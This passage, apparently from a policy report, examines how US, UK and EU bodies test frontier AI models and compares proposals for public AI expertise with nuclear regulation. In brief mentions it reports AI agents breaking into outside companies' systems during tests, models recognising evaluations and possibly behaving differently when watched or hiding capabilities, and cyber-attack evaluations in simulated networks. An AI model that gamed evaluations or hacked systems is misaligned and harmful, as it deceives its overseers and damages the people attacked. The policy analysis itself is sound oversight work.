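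President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Testing continued, and in May 2026 the centre signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and disclosed that it had renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The tests draw on a group of experts from several agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and computer security service.

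Within days, the centre's staff had to take down the web page announcing the new agreements. *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said nobody told them why. The Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director in April and reportedly forced him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then.

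Developers usually protect a released model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and adding separate filters that block some conversations. For its tests of American models in the summer of 2026, CAISI received versions with the filters switched off but the trained refusals still active. A low score on a hacking test could therefore be partly due to the model refusing to try.

### How far behind is DeepSeek?

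The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows how a small government team can check a developer's claims. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. DeepSeek reported that V4 performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models.

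| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting software in another language (unpublished test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Fixing real software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The differences were small on well-known public tests and large on PortBench, the software-rewriting test that CAISI wrote and kept private. A model's training data may include a public test or something close to it. A developer can also choose which results to report. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any scores, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model correctly.

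The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who sit tests of varying difficulty. The chance p that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4, so its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If DeepSeek V4 has a 10 percent chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 9, and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 9, a 61 percent chance.

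In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues question the method's use for AI. Its standard tools assume many test-takers and fairly few questions, but AI benchmarks usually have few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may bunch together. CAISI fitted its scores on 35 models. It gave DeepSeek's score a margin of 28 points either way, but that margin does not account for the choice of benchmarks, which was the main reason CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed.

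CAISI also had an interest in the result, because it is part of a government that wants American AI to lead. Committing to the tests in advance was a good safeguard against bias. Outsiders could check part of the work by downloading the model and running the public benchmarks, but they could not run PortBench.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a testing scheme.

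The scheme required the agencies to write classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are over it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as the operators of critical infrastructure. This limited release may itself come before the public one. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

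The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. It does not name CAISI, although officials had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the order provided no new money, left the threshold undefined and allowed developers to decline to take part.

Keeping a benchmark classified prevents developers from training on it and lets the NSA test for attacks that would be reckless to describe publicly. But outsiders cannot examine the method, so only people with security clearances could make criticisms like those of Jiang and colleagues.

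A week after the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of them. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. Some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

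Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the centre publish where possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's public reports had steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. CAISI released two more reports on Chinese models in July, so the halt either began gradually or was meant mainly for American models. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

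### A framework nobody can read

The administration finished the framework at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The White House gave no details of the framework's tests or of how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The next day, officials told a handful of companies in a briefing that the framework would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Companies that were not briefed worried that they knew too little to decide whether to join.

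CBS News (2026) reported that the testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for the documents under the freedom of information law (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). No public version had appeared by early December.

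It is also unclear how voluntary the system is. In June the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, a step that the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called chaotic. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*, the two companies then limited new models to customers the administration had approved while it reviewed the models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

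The government can evidently stop the release of an AI model when it wants to. The NRC can stop a reactor, but it has to apply published rules, give its reasons on the record and defend them in court if someone sues. When the AEC kept its advisers' letter confidential in 1956, it at least had a formal permit process that Senator Anderson could attack. An AI company that disagrees with the NSA about a model has no comparable procedure, and neither does a citizen who thinks the NSA has been too lenient.

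### Answering to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

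Some critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. Nobody has shown that officials changed a result, but once the centre stopped publishing, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing if they had.

The arrangement resembles the old AEC more than the NRC. Trump's order aims both to promote American AI and to guard against its dangers, and the people overseeing the testers are responsible for both. In September he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying who would check compliance. The AEC had the advantage of employing or funding most of the country's reactor experts.

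### Britain's larger institute

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That year the institute reported a budget of £66 million a year and had more than 100 technical staff. It can also use the government's research supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, which the institute shares with university researchers. That is under 3 percent of the number in Colossus, but it is plenty for testing.

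In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. They describe the work in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The testers gave each model initial access to the network and let it work by itself.

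Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models succeeded six and seven times. With so few attempts, a model that succeeds once in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so success there shows that it could attack small, poorly protected companies.

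The way Kimi was hosted limited what the testers could run, so they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks and gave its score a wider margin of error. An NRC reviewer facing a similar obstacle could have held up the licence until the applicant removed it.

Britain's government has considered giving the institute legal backing. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In September 2026 the institute still relied on voluntary arrangements, and it could not compel access when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. A British law might not have been enough either, because Anthropic withheld the model partly at the US government's request and would have had to choose between that request and a British order.

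### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has the legal powers that the American and British testers lack. Its AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. Under Article 93 it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw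 or recall the model.

A company that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026.

The Commission's powers still fall short of nuclear licensing, which requires approval before a power station starts up. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold, but it can release the model without waiting for approval. The Commission would therefore usually be examining a model that people were already using.

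The EU's AI Office also has few testers and must hire much of its expertise from outside. It had about 125 staff in 2025, many of them working on law, research funding or industrial policy, and it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with assessing dangerous capabilities. Britain's testers are more experienced, but Britain, unlike the EU, has no power to make companies cooperate.

### Where the government knows more

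Nuclear weapons are the clear exception to the companies' lead. Weapons design is still secret, so an AI developer's staff mostly cannot tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is accurate enough to be dangerous. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads, has the knowledge to judge this.

NNSA specialists began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in April 2024. Anthropic (2025) described the result in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The specialists listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one on a subject such as nuclear medicine or power stations. They wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed them to share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations with Claude.

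The two sides tested it on hundreds of artificial conversations. It caught 94.8 percent of those about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of 96 percent.

The lack of false alarms in the test does not show that the true rate is low. If the test had included 100 harmless conversations, seeing no false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent. Even a much lower rate matters when millions of people use the model. If 10 conversations in a million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. After Anthropic put the classifier into use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic sorted them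 out with a second step that compares groups of related conversations.

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the closest that AI oversight has come to the first of the three explanations for the nuclear regulator's expertise, that a government knows a hazard because it created it. But the NNSA's knowledge is about bombs, and it needed Anthropic's permission to test Claude. Anthropic runs the classifier and decides how to respond when it flags something. The government has similar secret knowledge of cyberattacks, which is presumably why Trump gave the NSA its role in the 2026 order, but companies and private researchers also know a great deal about them.

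### Evaluators without a government

Private organisations do much of the outside testing. The best known is METR, a non-profit research group in California that measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete by itself, in terms of the hours a skilled person would need to do them. METR says it is funded mainly by donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and free computing. Other evaluators are paid by the companies whose models they test.

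OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people question both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. In 2001, Edwin Lyman similarly questioned the independence of the NRC's private contractors, because most of their income came from the nuclear industry. METR takes no fee from developers, which helps protect its independence. But it still needs access to their next models, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can give its next model to a different evaluator.

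### The five questions for AI

Developers produce most of the safety data, but governments can now produce some that no company has published. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, released no results on hacking, on safeguards or on whether outsiders can hijack the model when it works as an agent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered all three. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack. Governments still rarely see data from training, when a developer might first notice that something is wrong.

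AI testing is done on computers, which a government can rent. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it did not need Z.ai's permission. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, and had to trust that these were the models the companies would release. Government testers therefore depend least on companies when testing Chinese open-weight models and most when testing the strongest models, which are American and closed.

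CAISI uses both its own tests and tests written by AI companies. It wrote PortBench and runs many of its tests with Inspect, free software from the British institute. OpenAI developed two of the other benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, and its own models were then scored on them. In July 2026 NIST announced a testing platform with exclusive data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October Scale AI released DualChem, 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale developed them under a research agreement with CAISSI, which chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which trains frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

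Governments pay their own testers, but many of them learned the field at AI companies. Burns came from Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the 1950s the AEC's hazards group could recruit from the state's own nuclear programme, whereas AI testing bodies must hire from the industry at government salaries. A good tester can earn far more by going back.

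The European Commission can legally compel companies to give it access to their models, but the British government cannot. American officials have pressed companies into holding back models, but they did so under a framework that the public has not seen and that a later administration could drop without asking Congress.

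## Proposals for a public source of AI expertise, and how well the nuclear comparison holds

The US government still owns the laboratories that its nuclear programme created, and some proposals for overseeing AI would use them. The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 US Senate bill. Other proposals would rely on contract research centres, accredited private auditors, testers who work inside the AI companies, or public computers large enough to train frontier models.

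### A testing programme at the Energy Department

The most direct proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone developing such a model would have to hand over its code, weights, training data and training details on request.

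The department would run classified tests, including attempts by teams as skilled as real attackers to break the model's safeguards. It would bring in outside assessors where it could and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering standards and licensing. The department would also have to draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

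The bill goes further on access than any current American law on AI. It would let government testers see training data, which they rarely see now. But it forbids release only by developers who refuse to take part, and fines them at least $1 million a day. A developer that handed over everything could still release a model that had done badly in every test. Unlike the NRC, the Energy Department could not refuse permission until Congress acted on the plan.

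Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, nevertheless called it a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into an active one. It also noted that the bill provides no new money. A programme without a budget would have to compete with the department's other work for staff and computers, as the AEC's regulators did with reactor development in the 1960s. By contrast, the Senate's 2024 bill would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. The money would have covered building AI models as well as evaluating their risks, but the bill never became law.

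In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) that senators in both parties expected no movement. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it.

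### What the Genesis Mission does

The Energy Department already runs a large AI programme, but it is for scientific research. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He ordered the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools into one platform, train models for research and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The order does not cover testing or licensing the models that companies sell.

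In July 2026, the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The money is for research on childhood cancer, the electricity grid, new materials and many other subjects, and for designing parts of nuclear weapons faster. A shared system called the American Science Cloud gives researchers across the laboratories access to models, data and computing power, according to GovCIO Media's *More agencies join Genesis Mission to further AI enabled research*.

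The laboratories that once taught companies about reactors now get much of their advanced AI from companies. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. By July 2026 the programme's partners had promised more than $800 million in support, including computing credits and access to their models, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

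Genesis could still produce people who know how to test AI, since scientists who train models on federal data will learn much of what a tester needs. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also says the department is developing tests of whether models could contribute to chemical, biological and nuclear threats or to cyberattacks on the power grid. The same page opens with a promise that the United States will lead the world in AI.

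The Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) lists teams for model evaluation and for safety and security in the same consortium as a team for AI self-improvement. People in the AEC of the 1950s similarly thought that safety research was inseparable from development. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* reports that one project aims to halve reactor development time, partly by using AI in licensing, so the department would be using one technology it promotes to speed up the approval of another.

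### Assessors that developers do not pay

A federally funded research centre works under long-term government sponsorship, with limits on outside work meant to prevent conflicts of interest. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories have this status. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed using such centres to check the government's own classified AI tests.

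The proposal addresses a weakness in Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models cross it. The Defense Department would appoint research centres as outside assessors, but the agencies would still make the final decision. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a centre at the research organisation MITRE and another at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Federation doesn't estimate the total cost, but says it would be manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

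This would make the experts largely independent of developers, because they would not rely on developers for income. It would make them less independent of the government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, the NSA is part of that department, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre works mainly for the NSA. An assessor in that position may catch a technical mistake but would find it awkward to say that its sponsor had gone easy on a company. Access would also stay voluntary.

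In September, the Federation of American Scientists had proposed a more open system, a federal clearinghouse for private auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign each company an auditor. Developers would therefore pay for their audits without choosing who did them, much as NRC licensees pay fees for inspections without choosing their inspectors.

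Unlike NRC oversight, the clearinghouse would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could leave. It would work better with a law that made audits compulsory. In early December a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies that have already picked their own auditors will have little reason to accept an assigned one.

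Bhardwaj drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), arguing that AI companies should regulate themselves, as he thinks the nuclear industry managed to do. The utilities did set up a form of self-regulation after Three Mile Island. Because they knew an accident at one plant would hurt them all, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect and rate each plant. But the institute keeps its ratings confidential, and it has always worked alongside a regulator that can close a plant.

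### Government testers inside the companies

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before each release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

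The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government testers inside the companies to test models before developers used them internally and before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models grew in ability, or require a given amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as the power to ban fully automated AI research.

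The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, so posting officials on site is a familiar idea. It also resembles the clause in the 1974 Act that gave the NRC access to federal facilities so that it could build up its expertise. Officials who watch a model being trained can learn things they could not learn from the finished product. But the companies would own the facilities, and the testers would depend on them for much of what they learned. A tester who spends two years at a company might also take a job there. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it has only one Republican sponsor.

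### Public computing and a state-run project

People who want governments to own AI machines usually take CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. European states founded it in 1954 to build accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. It now costs them a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

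The European Commission used the name for a different kind of project. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", in a partnership she called "akin to a CERN for AI". Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, about half as many as Colossus had that spring. The gigafactories were meant to let European scientists and companies train very large models, and companies would share the cost. Regulators might learn a great deal there if they had guaranteed time on the machines, much as the NRC had a right to use the Energy Department's laboratories.

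An American task force made a smaller proposal in 2023, a national resource costing $2.6 billion over six years that would give university researchers computing power and data. The resource would support research on how AI models work and fail, but would not be enough to train models like the companies' best.

A state-run frontier project would go furthest. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. It suggested long-term contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies, so companies would still do much of the work, as Du Pont and General Electric did at Hanford.

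The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or around $35 billion at 2025 prices. In October 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend $91 billion to $93 billion on capital investment that year, most of it on servers and data centres. A government could still outspend one company, but a project on the Manhattan Project's scale would no longer be enough.

The table sets each proposal against the five questions about dependence.

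| Proposal | Who produces the safety data? | Who owns the test facilities? | Who owns the calculation tools? | Who employs and pays the experts? | Can the regulator compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department programme | The department and developers | The department | The department | The department and its contractors | Yes, including weights and training data |
| Research centres as assessors | Little change | The government and its centres | The NSA, with an outside check | Centres under government contract | No |
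| Clearinghouse | Accredited auditors and developers | Mostly auditors | Mostly auditors | Auditors, from industry fees | No, companies opt in |
| Testers inside companies | The regulator and developers | Mostly developers | The regulator, in part | The Commerce Department | Yes |
| Public computing | More from universities | Governments, often with companies | Shared | Universities and public bodies | No |
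| State-run project | The state, for its own models | The state | The state | The state and its contractors | Only to its own models |

### What the Office of Research's old budget would buy

In fiscal 1982, near its peak, the NRC's Office of Research cost $220 million, or about $735 million at 2025 prices. An AI testing body with that budget would have more than seventy times as much as CAISSI. Suppose it spent the money like this:

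- $200 million on 500 technical staff, at $400,000 each including overheads. Companies pay their best researchers far more.
- $300 million on computing. At $3 an hour that pays for 100 million chip-hours, or about 11,400 advanced chips running all year.
- $235 million on secure buildings, biology and weapons specialists at the national laboratories, and outside contracts.

It could easily afford this testing. If one attempt at a long task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, costs $100 in computing, a thousand attempts would cost $100,000. If a model succeeded in a hundred of them, its true success rate would very probably lie between 8 and 12 percent, whereas the ten attempts that the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3 left its true rate very uncertain. Running 20,000 attempts at various tasks for each of thirty models a year would cost $60 million, a fifth of the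 computing budget.

Training a rival model is another matter. An advanced chip does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps a third of that in practice. A model at the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold would then need

10²⁶ ÷ (3.3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 83 million chip-hours. At $3 each that comes to $250 million, most of the body's computing budget, and its 11,400 chips would need about ten months. Colossus, with 200,000 chips, could do it in 17 days. The final training run is also only part of the cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing OpenAI paid for in its 2024 research went on experiments and other work besides the final runs of the models it released.

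OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to The Information. At that rate, it would spend 18 times as much in a year as this hypothetical public body. By comparison, the utilities' research institute outspent the NRC on nuclear research by less than two to one in 2001.

A useful middle course between testing models and training full-size ones would be to train small ones. Training a model at LOFT's scale, with one forty-fifth of 10²⁶ operations, would cost less than $6 million. The body could therefore afford ten a year, and could deliberately train them badly to see how dangerous behaviour arises. Whether the results would apply to full-size models is one of the harder questions in the comparison.

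### How well the comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the most thorough survey of the subject, reviews 43 works. Many deal with weapons-related questions, such as how to prevent an arms race or whether AI needs an international inspection agency. Newer works examine how bodies such as the NRC supervise companies and reach fairly optimistic conclusions. Several of these propose a single outside regulator with deep technical expertise of its own, and some would add private auditors.

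Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that companies lead AI development, and that people disagree about AI's dangers, whereas they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, since people can also learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. Her reply is fair, but she included only works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, so her sample was less likely to include people who found the comparison worthless.

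Most of these objections weaken the case for an AI treaty more than the case for public expertise. Inspectors may struggle to find a hidden AI model, but a domestic regulator usually knows who the developers are. The objection about companies is more serious. The AEC owned the data and the plants even where Du Pont or Westinghouse did the work, so what the contractors learned also belonged to the government. A government that rents a company's model learns how it behaves but little about how the company made it.

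AI also changes faster than a regulator can learn. If Chinese open-weight models stay about eight months behind the American leaders, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4, a review of a leading model that took 14 months, as Clinch River's did, would end about six months after anyone could download an equally capable model. Testers can work faster than that, but their tests lose value over time because developers can train on public benchmarks. A reactor vendor that knows LOFT's measurements in advance can only use them to improve its computer code.

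The shortage of staff has a closer parallel in nuclear regulation, where it helped delay a separate regulator from 1957 until 1974. Creating an AI regulator could not be delayed that long.

Then there is the lack of a theory. Reactor engineers start from equations for the flow of heat, water and neutrons, which hold at any size. AI researchers have something much weaker, a pattern that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. A language model's average error L in predicting the next piece of text falls smoothly as the computing C used to train it grows:

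L ∝ C^−0.05

Multiplying the computation by 45 therefore lowers the error by about 17 percent. The formula does not predict whether the larger model can break into a network or deceive its users. Small models are useful for finding out how such behaviour could start, but a regulator could not rely on them as the NRC relied on LOFT.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate. The Idaho engineers had the equations and still failed to predict the early cooling in LOFT's first test. The AEC also issued permits for reactors several times larger than any the utilities had run, before its laboratories found that emergency water might not reach the core. It responded by requiring pessimistic assumptions in safety calculations and lower power at some plants. An AI regulator with the legal authority could do something similar by limiting who may use a model, or which tools it can control, until tests had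 reduced the uncertainty.

AI testers have one large advantage in that they can copy a model exactly and run the copies side by side, without rebuilding anything. LOFT's experiments took years, and engineers then had to infer from a scaled-down reactor how real plants would behave. An AI tester with the right version can test the same model that people will use.

But unlike a reactor, a model may behave differently when it is being watched. Researchers have found models that recognise some tests as tests, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes an AI system "hiding its true capabilities" among the incidents its testers would look for. Good results from a thousand attempts are weak evidence if the model would have behaved differently outside the laboratory. Checking for this may require access to the model's internal workings, which only the developer can give if the weights are not public.

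### Secrecy and promotion

A public source of expertise would have interests of its own. The AEC employed the country's best reactor scientists and still kept the failed cooling tests of 1970 from Congress for months. A state AI laboratory could also withhold a result that embarrassed its minister or helped a foreign competitor.

Several of the proposals risk this. The Hawley-Blumenthal tests would be classified. The developer would receive reports and Congress a summary, but the bill does not require the department to publish any of them. The department would also be testing companies whose models and computing credits its own flagship programme uses. The problem would be worse with a state-run frontier project, because the government would be judging a model it had paid for and wanted to succeed.

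Hatz's survey includes two warnings about secrecy. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had undermined the Manhattan Project's security, and concluded that even security at that level would not gain much time for safety work on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberations. The AEC's history supports their argument, since its advisers' doubts about the Lagoona Beach reactor had little influence while only the agency knew of them.

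Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help anyone who wanted to copy the attack. But testers can publish how well a model did without publishing its method. The British and American institutes published how far Kimi K3 got in a simulated attack.

Leaving the testing to developers would not avoid the problem, because they have trade secrets and sell the product. The AEC's useful lesson is to separate the testers from whoever promotes the technology. Congress did this in 1974 by creating the NRC, which had no national laboratories of its own but could buy their services. An AI regulator could have the same right to buy the services of the Energy Department's specialists and supercomputers while the department continued to promote AI.

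The three Commerce Department proposals would achieve only part of this separation. The department's job includes promoting American business, and it already houses CAISSI, whose staff the administration has asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A separate commission like the NRC would be further from both business promotion and the White House. However, the Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the president's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, have made federal agencies less independent. Trump also dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause. An AI regulator with the NRC's legal form would therefore start with less protection from presidential control than the NRC had for its first fifty years.
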